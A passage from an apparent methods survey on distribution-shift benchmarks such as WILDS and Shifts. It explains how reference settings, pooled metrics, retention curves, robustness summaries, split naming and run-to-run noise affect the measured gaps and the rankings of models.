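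**Test-to-test** controls for difficulty most directly, because both models are tested on the same records and the reference model is trained only on records of that kind. It needs a second training set as large as the original. None of the ten WILDS datasets has enough shifted data for this, but Koh and colleagues used the setting on several datasets that they later left out of the benchmark, including the ENCODE genomics data. For the protein MAX, a model trained on other cell types scored 45.0 on liver, 23 points lower than on the cell types it was trained on. A model trained on liver cells scored 57.6. About 11 of the 23 points were therefore due to difficulty, which fits the lower quality of the liver data.

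In this setting, a reference model with less training data than the standard model will score too low, which makes the shift look too small. This may have happened with some Amazon categories, which had far fewer than the million reviews available to the standard model.

A reference model that has to handle only one domain can also have an unfair advantage. For another protein, JUND, models trained on several cell types averaged 54.1 on those types and 42.9 on new ones, a gap of 11.2 points. Models trained and tested on a single cell type averaged 62.4, and using them as the reference widens the gap to 19.5. The 8.3-point difference between the two references made Koh and colleagues doubt that one model could fit all the cell types, a problem that a more robust training method is unlikely to fix.

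Some of the difficulty can come from the metric, because average precision tends to be lower when positive cases are rare. Of the eight cell types for MAX, GM12878 has the smallest share of binding sites, 0.19% of positions compared with 0.42% to 0.65% for the others. It also has the lowest test-to-test score, 49.2. Models trained on other cell types scored 46.3 on it, only 2.9 points lower, so the shift explains little of its low score.

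**Mixed-to-test** also keeps the test records the same but needs fewer shifted records for training. It shows whether one model can handle both kinds of data. In the WILDS poverty data, where a model estimates household wealth from satellite images, the correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.82 in countries included in training and 0.78 in new countries. When the model was trained on images from all the countries, the correlation was 0.83 in both groups. The new countries were therefore no harder to predict, so the whole drop came from the shift.

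Mixed-to-test usually underestimates the effect of the shift, especially if the mixture contains few shifted records. For the tumour images, Koh and colleagues could move only one of the test hospital's ten slides into training. This added roughly 5,000 images, about 6% of the test set, to a training set of 302,436. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. More slides would probably have raised it further, so the true effect of the shift is likely to be larger than 11.9 points.

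**Train-to-train** is the ordinary comparison between matched and shifted scores. It needs no extra training because the same model produces both scores. But the two test sets contain different records, so any difference in their difficulty counts as part of the gap. This matters less if the designer assigned many domains to the two sides at random, as with the camera traps and code repositories in WILDS.

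Scores can differ even between randomly chosen groups of cameras. The 32 development cameras and 48 test cameras were both chosen at random, but the same model had a macro F1 of 37.4 on the first group and 31.0 on the second. Koh and colleagues chose the model on the development cameras, which may explain a little of this difference. They attribute part of it to the mix of species, since macro F1 averages over the species in each set. Plain accuracy was higher on the test cameras, at 71.6% compared with 62.7% on the development cameras, partly because the development cameras took fewer empty photographs. Koh and colleagues expect the 16-point gap in macro F1 to persist under a stricter comparison, but they haven't tested this.

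**The average setting** applies when every group appears in training and the concern is the worst-performing group, whose score is compared with the model's average over all groups. This comparison is practical when groups are too small to train on separately. In the WILDS data on toxic online comments, for example, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training set.

But some groups may simply be harder, perhaps because the people who labelled the comments disagreed more about them. The worst group also has to score below the average unless all groups score the same, so some gap is almost inevitable. In the Amazon data, the average accuracy is 71.9%, and the shifted score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, 53.8%. Each reviewer has about 75 test reviews. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance would still spread the measured accuracies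 with a standard deviation of

√(0.719 × 0.281 / 75) ≈ 5.2 points

The 10th percentile would then be about 65%, nearly 7 points below the average. Chance adds much less than that to the actual 18.1-point gap, because the variances of independent sources of spread add together. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, removing the chance variation would shrink the gap by only one or two points.

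**A random split** shuffles the original and shifted records together, then draws training and test sets of the usual sizes. It is simple, but most of its test records may be of the original kind, so it doesn't control for difficulty. WILDS uses it for predicting the biological activity of molecules, where each domain is a group of molecules with the same core structure. A mixed-to-test comparison is impossible there because every test domain contains a single molecule, and moving it into the training set would leave nothing in that domain to test. Many molecules in the random test set also have core structures that don't appear in the training set, so Koh and colleagues think the resulting gap is probably too small.

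### Why the WILDS gaps cannot be ranked

The main results in WILDS combine four of these settings:

| Dataset | Metric | Reference setting | Reference score | Shifted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | worst-group accuracy | average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Tumour images (Camelyon17) | accuracy | train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | worst-region accuracy | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
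| Camera traps | macro F1 | train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Wheat | accuracy | mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | accuracy | mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Molecules | average precision | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |

A reader might conclude that a new hospital harms a model more than a few years' difference in satellite images, because the gap is 22.9 points for the tumour images and 16.3 for the satellite images. But the reference settings differ. Koh and colleagues also report the scores needed to compare four datasets under the same two settings:

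| Dataset | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst region | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Wheat | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| Tumour images | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| Cell images | 6.0 | 9.9 |

The satellite images have a larger gap than the tumour images in both columns. The main results reverse this order only because they take one figure from each column. The gap for wheat also becomes larger than the gap for the tumour images when both use the same setting.

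For the cell images, the mixed-to-test gap is the larger one. The task is to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received, and models do worse on a rare cell type that is slightly more common in the matched test set. This makes the matched score too low, so the gap understates the effect of the shift. The train-to-train gap for the tumour images has the opposite problem. The matched test images come from the same slides as the training images, so the matched score of 93.2% is probably too high.

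Even with one setting, the gaps wouldn't be fully comparable. In the mixed-to-test comparisons, the training sets contain different shares of shifted records, and a point of worst-region accuracy isn't equivalent to a point of average accuracy. Koh and colleagues also tuned the reference models for shifted data, which they say makes all the gaps slightly too small.

The choice of reference also affects how much progress a new method seems to make. Suppose a method raised accuracy on the overseas wheat from 49.6% to 56%. It would close almost half of the gap to the mixed-training score of 63.3%, but less than a quarter of the gap to the European score of 77.1%. The mixed-training score is a more realistic target, though a better model could exceed it.

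### The stop-and-frisk data

Koh and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether a pedestrian stopped by police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. They used data from 506,283 stops in New York between 2009 and 2012. Officers found a weapon in 3.5% of the stops. They oppose the policy behind these stops and any algorithmic version of it, and used the data as a realistic example of large differences between groups.

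They trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on the next two years. They set its threshold so that it would find 60% of all the weapons, then measured its precision, the share of flagged people who actually had a weapon. Precision was much lower for Black pedestrians than for white ones. If the cause were a poor match between the training data and this group, a model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians should do better. Both models below trained on 155,929 stops:

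| Training data | Precision, Black | Precision, Hispanic | Precision, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops of all pedestrians | 13.5% | 18.3% | 36.2% |
| stops of Black pedestrians only | 13.1% | 17.4% | 36.0% |

The specialised model did no better for Black pedestrians. Specialising by location did not help either. Precision was lowest in the Bronx, at 7.5%, and a model trained only on stops there had a precision of 7.4%.

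More than 90% of the stops in the training data involved Black or Hispanic pedestrians, so the worst-served groups were not rare there either. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Among people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, Black people were one-fifth as likely as white people to have one. Precision tends to be low when few of the people stopped are armed, so much of the disparity probably reflects whom officers chose to stop.

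The test-to-test comparison found almost no gap, whereas a comparison with the average score would have shown a large one that a reader could easily have mistaken for a shift. Koh and colleagues therefore saw no reason to try a training method that gives more weight to the worst group, but they thought extra features might help. They tested only logistic regression, so a more flexible model might still benefit from specialised training.

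### References for the Shifts datasets

All five Shifts datasets provide train-to-train comparisons as released, although the match is looser for translation. Users can also apply the average setting to groups within the matched data, for example by comparing the score on the worst of the three training climates with the average over all three. This comparison can't measure the canonical weather shift, because the training data include no Snow or Polar stations.

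The other settings require a new partition. For the weather data, a team that has the targets could move half of the 576,626 shifted evaluation records into training and test on the rest, keeping each station's records together to limit leakage. The moved records would make up only 9% of a training set of the original size, so the mixed-to-test reference would probably understate the shift. To get an equal mixture, the team could combine the 288,313 moved records with the same number of original ones. They would then have to retrain the original model on 576,626 records as well, to give both models the same amount of data.

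The earlier retraining experiments by Malinin and colleagues can't replace this reference, because neither added summer records from snowy or polar stations.

The driving data are easier to use because the scenes set aside for training include unused ones from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. A team can replace some of the Moscow training scenes with these without changing the shifted evaluation set.

The shifted evaluation sets for the brain scans and the ship data are private, so outside teams can build a mixed reference only for the shifted development sets. For the brain scans, that means dividing 25 scans from Ljubljana between training and testing, which is too few for a precise result. The organisers could run the same comparison on the private data and publish the scores.

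### Cheaper references

When a benchmark already has a random split, researchers can often get a mixed-to-test reference from it with little extra work. A model trained on the random split has seen both matched and shifted records. Its score on only the shifted records in the random test set controls for difficulty, which its score on the whole set does not.

*TokaMark* suits this approach because it splits the same fusion experiments both randomly and chronologically. A researcher could train one model on each split and compare their scores on the same late experiments. The researcher would first have to shrink the random training set to the size of the chronological one.

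The same idea would help with the traffic benchmarks by Navarro and colleagues, whose control models were trained on a random sample of scenes. About 1,000 scenes (15% of 15% of 45,000) should be in both the control's test set and the BackgroundAgents test set. If the control models also did badly on those scenes after background traffic was deleted, the difference in training data couldn't be the main reason for the higher error.

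In other cases, such as the Shifts translation data, too few shifted records exist to fill a training set. Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, dealt with this problem by adapting existing models with 8, 16 or 32 examples from the test domain, such as one company's software. They compared each adapted model with one given the same number of examples from random other domains. Because the number of examples was equal, a general benefit from seeing examples couldn't explain the difference.

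For CodeT5, a model with 700 million parameters, the task was to summarise functions from companies absent from the training data. The scores are in BLEU, where higher is better:

| Examples | From the test company | From random companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 11.4 |

The reference score was still rising at 32 examples, so it probably underestimates how well the model could do without a shift. But a few examples may mainly teach the model how a company words its summaries, and matching that wording raises BLEU. The difference was much smaller when CodeT5 wrote functions instead of summaries, with scores of 16.4 and 14.4 on a related measure after 32 examples.

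These results come from older models, and the difference varied greatly between them. With eight examples in the prompt, Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, scored 20.7 on summaries when the examples came from the test company and 6.7 when they were random. ChatGPT scored 7.5 and 6.5. Arakelyan and colleagues found that ChatGPT often refused to answer when the input was vague. Each refusal scored zero, which lowered both averages and hid part of the benefit of relevant examples.

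## Comparing models and published results

To rank models on a partition, researchers have to combine several scores into one. The simplest way is to score all the test records together, as Malinin and colleagues do for the main Shifts results. A pooled score depends on both the model and the share of shifted records in the test, which the designers choose.

### Pooled scores

The temperature error in the Shifts weather data is a root mean squared error, so pooling means averaging the squared errors and taking the root at the end. The single models have an error of 1.60 °C on the 561,105 matched evaluation records and 2.60 °C on the 576,626 shifted ones. If s is the share of shifted records, the pooled error is

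√((1 − s) · 1.60² + s · 2.60²)

Here s is 0.507, which gives a pooled error of 2.165 °C. Malinin and colleagues report 2.16 °C, which agrees within rounding. If only 10% of the records were shifted, the same models would have a pooled error of 1.73 °C.

The mix of matched and shifted data differs between tasks, and even between the development and evaluation sets of one task. In the driving data, the pooled evaluation error of 0.880 lies 20% of the way from the matched error (0.829) to the shifted one (1.084), so the shifted data have a weight of 20%, although they make up 27% of the scenes. In the development set their weight is only 12%. Presumably the score is averaged over vehicles instead of scenes, and Moscow scenes contain more vehicles to predict. Even if a model's matched and shifted errors were the same in both sets, its pooled error would be higher on the evaluation set.

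Readers can recompute a pooled score for a different mix of matched and shifted records only if the metric is an average over records, which macro F1 is not. For precipitation, macro F1 is 42.9 on the matched evaluation records, 21.5 on the shifted ones, and 34.4 on both together, whereas a weighted average of the first two scores would be 32.1.

The mix can also decide which model wins. In this invented example, model A has an error of 1.50 °C on matched records and 2.80 °C on shifted ones, and model B has errors of 1.70 °C and 2.50 °C:

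| Share of shifted records | Pooled error of A (°C) | Pooled error of B (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.68 | 1.80 |
| 29% | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.14 |

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) combines the predictions of eight language models. Its method, RSE, weights the models so that performance falls slowly when label frequencies change. The researchers compare it with standard weights, which minimise the average error on the training data. One task is to grade film reviews on a five-point scale, and the researchers gradually replace the ordinary test reviews with reviews from the hardest grade. With no replacement, RSE has an accuracy of 48.0% and the standard weights 52.9%. With full replacement, RSE has 36.3% and the standard weights 28.3%. The two methods are equally accurate when about 38% of the test reviews have been replaced.

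An average over many mixes still depends on how the mixes are spaced. Cetinkaya and colleagues average over eleven mixes, and RSE leads the standard weights by 3.4 points. But they spaced the mixes evenly by a statistical distance, which puts nine of the eleven above the break-even point. If the mixes were spaced evenly by each partition's share of the data, the lead would be about 1.6 points.

### Error-retention curves

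Malinin and colleagues also want a score that rewards good uncertainty estimates. They use the error-retention curve, which imitates a model that can pass difficult cases to a human expert. To draw one:

1. Sort the test records by the model's uncertainty.
2. Replace the predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain.
3. After each replacement, calculate the average error over all the records, counting the replaced ones as zero.
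4. Plot this error against the share of predictions still in use.

The score is the area under the curve (R-AUC), and lower is better. A model can reduce it by predicting more accurately or by assigning its highest uncertainty to its largest errors. If a model's uncertainty is unrelated to its errors, the order of replacement is random, the curve is a straight line, and the area is half the average error.

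This lets us check the published areas for temperature on the evaluation data, which are 2.32 for single models and 1.34 for the ensemble. If the curves use squared errors, as these values suggest, a random order would give about 2.3 and 2.0, respectively. By this measure, the single models' uncertainty estimates would be hardly better than random, while the ensemble's would reduce the area by a third.

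The area inherits the pooled score's dependence on the mix. Suppose every matched record has a squared error of a, every shifted record has one of b, and the model is more uncertain about every shifted record than about any matched one. The areas are then

random order: ½ · (a + s · (b − a))

shifted records first: ½ · (a + s² · (b − a))

With the weather errors, a is 2.56 and b is 6.76:

| Share of shifted records | Area, random order | Area, shifted records first | Reduction |
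|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.33 | 1.81 | 23% |
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.30 | 13% |

The same uncertainty estimates look less useful when fewer records are shifted. The proportion of shifted records also affects the result at a single point on the curve. Malinin and colleagues assume that a service would refuse at most 5% of its inputs. Refusing 5% can cover at most a tenth of the shifted records if half of all records are shifted, but up to half of them if a tenth are shifted.

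When most errors are of similar size, the area depends more on the quality of the predictions than on the uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues therefore add a second curve. They call a prediction acceptable if its error is below a fixed limit, such as one degree, and use an F1 score to measure how well the uncertainty identifies acceptable predictions. This score also changes with the mix of matched and shifted records, because fewer predictions are acceptable on shifted records.

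Retention scores can reverse a ranking based on error alone. The driving baselines include two types of imitation model, BC and DIM. On the pooled evaluation data, the BC ensemble has a worse likelihood score than DIM (65.2 compared with 56.7) but a better area under the retention curve (10.6 compared with 15.2). Lower is better for both measures. A team might prefer BC if it can hand cases to a human, and DIM otherwise.

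### Summaries of robustness

Researchers who keep the matched and shifted scores separate still have to decide how to compare them. The table applies several common summaries to two traffic models in the BackgroundAgents benchmark by Navarro and colleagues. Naive, their simplest model, uses only the car's own past path, and Wayformer is much larger.

| Summary | Naive | Wayformer | Better model |
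|---|---|---|---|
| Matched error | 12.02 | 2.90 | Wayformer |
| Shifted error | 13.40 | 3.49 | Wayformer |
| Absolute gap | 1.38 | 0.59 | Wayformer |
| Shifted error divided by matched error | 1.11 | 1.20 | Naive |
| Quality (higher is better) | 1.00 | 3.10 | Wayformer |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.92 | Naive |

Naive looks more robust by the ratio, even though its shifted error is almost four times as large. Navarro and colleagues explain that a weak model may get only a little worse because it already performed poorly. With accuracy scores, a weak model can also look more robust by the absolute gap. A model that guesses between two equally common answers is right 50% of the time on both splits, so it has no gap, while a model that falls from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points but is more accurate on both splits.

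The shifted score alone is the best guide for someone who will use the model only in the shifted setting. But it can't show whether a training method made a model more robust or just more accurate overall.

Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness in 2020 to separate the two. Researchers first plot the matched and shifted accuracy of many standard models and fit a trend β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of matched accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above the trend:

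effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(matched accuracy)

If standard models with 80% matched accuracy usually reach 60% on the shifted data, a model that scores 80% on the matched data and 66% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 6 points. This measure is fair to weak models because it compares each model with others of similar matched accuracy. But the result depends on which models the researchers used to estimate the expected shifted accuracy, and a model with high effective robustness can still score lower on the shifted data than another model.

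Navarro and colleagues score models on quality and stability, both based on the ratio of a reference error to the model's error. The reference for quality is Naive's error on the same split, and the reference for stability is the error of the same type of model trained and tested on the uniform control split. For each metric, they take the geometric mean of the ratios on the development and test sets, √(ratio on development × ratio on test), and then average over five metrics. For example, Wayformer's stability ratios on the BrierFDE metric are 2.792 / 2.901 = 0.96 on the development set and 2.806 / 3.486 = 0.80 on the test set, and their geometric mean is 0.88.

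Averaged over the three traffic benchmarks, the two scores rank the five models in nearly opposite orders. Navarro and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores measure different aspects of robustness, but much of the reversal comes from one benchmark. In Environments, where many of the held-out roads are straight, Naive has a stability of 1.19, so it seems to do better under the shift than without it. Its errors there are lower than in the control on both the development and the test set, which suggests that the scenes are easier rather than that the model is robust. Without Environments, Naive drops from first to fourth place in stability and Wayformer rises from fourth to second.

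None of these summaries shows how errors are distributed across domains. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy can be high while results for some subgroups are unacceptable, because a model relies on features that predict the label only on average. Reporting the result for the worst domain reveals this. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of five datasets that change over time, reports both the average over the test years and the result for the worst year. Its average weights every year equally, so it can differ from the accuracy over all records.

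A worst-domain score tends to fall as the number of domains grows. Suppose the domains were years, a model were equally accurate in every year, and chance moved each year's score by a standard deviation of one point. The worst score would be about 0.8 points below the average with three years and about 2.2 points below with 40.

The choice of domains also affects the scores, as *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows with coloured digits. Colour is a useful clue to the label in most of the domains, but in one the relationship is reversed, and standard methods do badly there. Adding another domain where colour helps left the worst score far from the median, while adding one where colour misleads brought the two much closer together.

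### Matched and shifted accuracy on a line

Measuring effective robustness requires a clear trend across models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such trends with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large image networks. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its matched accuracy, after rescaling both with the probit transform, which stretches the ends of the scale and makes the trends straighter. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that a straight line explains.

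| Data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built like the original | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, likewise | 219 | 0.996 |
| WILDS satellite images | 162 | 0.984 |
| WILDS camera traps, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| WILDS camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

In the cases examined closely, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating matched and shifted scores. If this held everywhere, the matched score would be enough to rank models, and the shifted split would only show how much each model's score drops.

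Miller and colleagues report exceptions to the correlation between matched and shifted accuracy. On Camelyon17, the WILDS tumour images, models with 95% matched accuracy had shifted accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. One possible cause of the spread is that images from the same slide or hospital are so alike that a model tends to get them all right or all wrong.

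The camera-trap data provide the clearest evidence that the partition itself affects results. Miller and colleagues found a weaker trend in a version that divided the matched records differently between training and test.

A small calculation shows how a designer can produce either pattern from one dataset. Suppose an object's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time everywhere, and its colour does so 90% of the time in the training data. Each model relies on colour for a share w of its answers and on shape for the rest, so its matched accuracy is 0.75 + 0.15w. The designer then selects shifted test records in which colour is more or less reliable:

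| How often colour is right in the shifted test | Shifted accuracy | As matched accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.75 + 0.10w | shifted accuracy rises |
| 75% | 0.75 | shifted accuracy stays the same |
| 10% | 0.75 − 0.65w | shifted accuracy falls |

The models and their training data are the same in all three rows. Real models also differ in general skill. Greater skill tends to raise both scores, which moves the points closer to a rising line. The pattern therefore depends on which models the researchers include as well as how they split the data.

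Researchers have made splits like the one in the last row. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025) divides breast scans either at random by patient or so that a feature such as ethnicity correlates with having a tumour in the training set but not in the test set. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a version of Camelyon17 in which the hospital perfectly predicts the tumour label in training but is unrelated to it in the 1,000-image test set. A model that recognised only the hospital would score 100% on matched data and 50% on that test set.

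Other recent results also count against a universal line. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, using more and more types of misleading visual cue. As the number of cue types grew, accuracy rose on images with new misleading cues and fell on images without any. The film-review results by Cetinkaya and colleagues compare six ways of weighting the same eight models. The ranking on the unshifted test reverses on the fully shifted test, apart from a tie for first place on the unshifted test.

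*ODP-Bench* (2025) gives indirect evidence about the cause. It tests methods that estimate a model's accuracy on unlabeled shifted data. These methods failed on datasets whose subgroups involve a strong misleading link between a feature and the label. They worked reasonably well on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, when the researchers instead formed subgroups by object category. For each of the seven categories, the average rank correlation between estimated and true accuracies was between 0.64 and 0.79.

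It is reasonable to expect shifted scores to rise with matched scores when the shift is an ordinary change of place or time and the models vary widely in skill. A benchmark most needs its shifted split when a feature that helps on the matched data causes errors on the shifted data, or when the models all have nearly the same matched score, because matched scores are then a poor guide to shifted scores.

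### Random and time-based splits in TabReD

The type of split can also change how methods rank, as Rubachev and colleagues found when they scored methods for tabular data on random and time-based splits of the TabReD datasets. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, had a larger lead over simple neural networks on the random splits. On the time-based splits, boosted trees and simple networks did best, while several newer designs, including ones that look up similar training records, lost the advantage they had shown on older benchmarks.

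One explanation is that some methods cope better with change over time. Another is that they benefit less from near-copies of test records in a randomly selected training set. The rankings alone can't distinguish between the two. Cai and Ye found on the same datasets that the exact time-based split also affects the rankings. A paper that reports "TabReD results" without specifying the split therefore leaves out part of what determined the ranking.

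### One name, several partitions

Published scores are comparable only if the papers used the same partition, and a shared dataset name doesn't guarantee this. For example, Cetinkaya and colleagues use HuffPost, a task in which a model assigns news headlines to categories. They train on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and test on those from 2016 to 2018. They credit this protocol to Yao and colleagues in the main text, but describe the splits in the appendix as official ones from WILDS. The split actually comes from *Wild-Time*, and the ten datasets in the original WILDS benchmark do not include HuffPost.

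*Wild-Time* is easy to confuse with WILDS because the names are similar, Pang Wei Koh worked on both benchmarks, and *Wild-Time* reuses the WILDS satellite images. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) merges the names into "WILDS-Time". *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) credits the *Wild-Time* headlines to a 2015 paper that is actually the source of the benchmark's school portraits. *HyperTime* (2023) names the right benchmark.

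The records differ too. Yao and colleagues have 63,907 headlines in 11 categories. Cetinkaya and colleagues keep 9 categories and list 35,558 training and 23,103 test headlines (58,661 in total), but elsewhere they put the dataset at over 84,000. Choosing among 9 categories is a different task from choosing among 11, so the 78.8% accuracy Cetinkaya and colleagues report isn't comparable with scores on the original version.

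Some papers use different dates under the same name or while citing the same source:

| Data | Paper | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Koh and colleagues | before 2013 | 2016 or later |
| Satellite images | Yao and colleagues | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 |
| Satellite images | *HyperTime* | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| Titles of research papers | *HyperTime* | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |
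| Titles of research papers | *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization* | first 9 years, from 2007 | last 7 years, to 2022 |

*HyperTime* states that it follows *Wild-Time* for the satellite images, but its test period begins three years earlier than the one *Wild-Time* describes. Record counts don't settle whether two papers used the same split either, because *Wild-Time* gives 118,886 satellite images in its overview and 141,696 in its description of the dataset.

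The altered version of Camelyon17 is a more extreme case. It tests whether a model relies on the hospital to predict the label, while the WILDS version tests the model on data from a new hospital. The two accuracies are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

### Noise from training runs and domains

Even on the same partition, a difference between two models may be due to chance. Training involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of the records, and a random seed fixes these choices for each run. The average accuracy of 70.3% that Koh and colleagues report for Camelyon17 has a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. If two methods both vary this much and each has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

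6.4 × √(2 / n)

The standard error of the difference between two methods is 5.2 points with three runs each and 2.9 points with ten. Even with ten runs each, a lead of less than about 6 points could plausibly be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 82 runs of each method.

More runs reduce only the noise from training. The variance of an average score has roughly three parts:

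variance ≈ σ_d² / D + σ_s² / S + σ_r² / N

D is the number of test domains, S the number of training runs and N the number of test records, and each σ is the standard deviation from that source. The last term is tiny in large benchmarks, but D is often below ten. For temperature, Malinin and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.03 °C between single models on the shifted evaluation set. That figure covers differences between training runs, but not how the result would change with data from another summer.

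In the invented example below, two models classify 10,000 images from each of four new hospitals:

| Hospital | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 93% | 1 |
| 2 | 85% | 87% | 2 |
| 3 | 78% | 79% | 1 |
| 4 | 65% | 69% | 4 |
| Average | 80% | 82% | 2 |

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws many new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculates the score on each. Resampling single images gives a standard error of 0.2 points for A's average. This error describes how precisely the test measured A at these four hospitals. A's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, so as an estimate for new hospitals, the average has a standard error of 11.5 / √4, or about 5.8 points.

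Resampling by domain accounts for this. The researcher draws four hospitals with replacement, keeps all the images from each, calculates the difference between the models, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Using the difference matters because hospitals that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, which gives a standard error of 0.7.

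With only four hospitals, even this method makes the interval too narrow. A t-interval, which allows for the small number, runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points, so B's lead at all four hospitals could still be chance. If two models were equally good, one of them would lead at all four hospitals 12.5% of the time. With six hospitals, one would lead at all of them about 3% of the time. With a single test hospital, as in Camelyon17, resampling cannot show how results vary between hospitals.

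The same limit applies to the HuffPost results. RSE leads the next-best methods by 0.4 points in overall accuracy and by 0.2 points in the worst year. Cetinkaya and colleagues support this lead with a bootstrap of 1,000 samples from the fixed test set. The bootstrap can establish a lead on headlines from those three years, but three years are too few to show that it would last into a fourth. Their results on CivilComments, the WILDS data on toxic comments, are a reason for caution. Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst-performing group, comes second there by both measures but last of the six optimised methods on HuffPost.

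### What a release has to fix

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz blame differences in datasets, model architectures and selection rules for making published comparisons unfair. A benchmark's designers can prevent most of this, along with the naming errors, by publishing the following with the data:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Record identifiers | a permanent identifier for every record, with its set, domain and date |
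| Split code | the script that makes the partition, with its random seed and a checksum of each input file |
| Version | a number that changes whenever a record is added, removed or moved |
| Permitted data | which pretrained models and outside data teams may use |
| Metric | the exact formula, including whether it averages over records or domains |
| Mix | the numbers of matched and shifted records in every pooled score |
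| Reference runs | the predictions of a few standard models on every test record, from several training runs |

Identifiers matter most for data that nobody can rebuild. Yandex, for instance, deleted the raw weather files after processing them because they took up too much disk space, so the published records are the only reference. A team that drops two categories can also use identifiers to publish a list of the records it kept.

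A benchmark with numbered versions needs a rule for whether scores on earlier versions still count. Malinin and colleagues plan to keep supporting earlier evaluation sets when they add data, but to treat them as obsolete when they correct errors. They also let others publish modified versions, provided these document the changes and cite the original. A modified version should also have its own name, since most readers will see only the name in a table of results.

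Yu and colleagues point out that the usual definition of domain generalisation doesn't mention pretrained weights, so two teams can both follow it even if one starts from a model that has seen far more data. A benchmark release should name the permitted starting models, or at least require each team to report which model it started from and the date that model's training data end.

Benchmark designers can help later comparisons most by publishing each standard model's prediction for every test record. Other researchers can then recalculate the model's score for a different mix, metric or set of domains without training anything. They can also resample the predictions by domain to estimate how large a lead must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance. A new team can run one of the standard models and compare its predictions with the published ones record by record, which would reveal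 whether the team's partition differs before it reports any scores.
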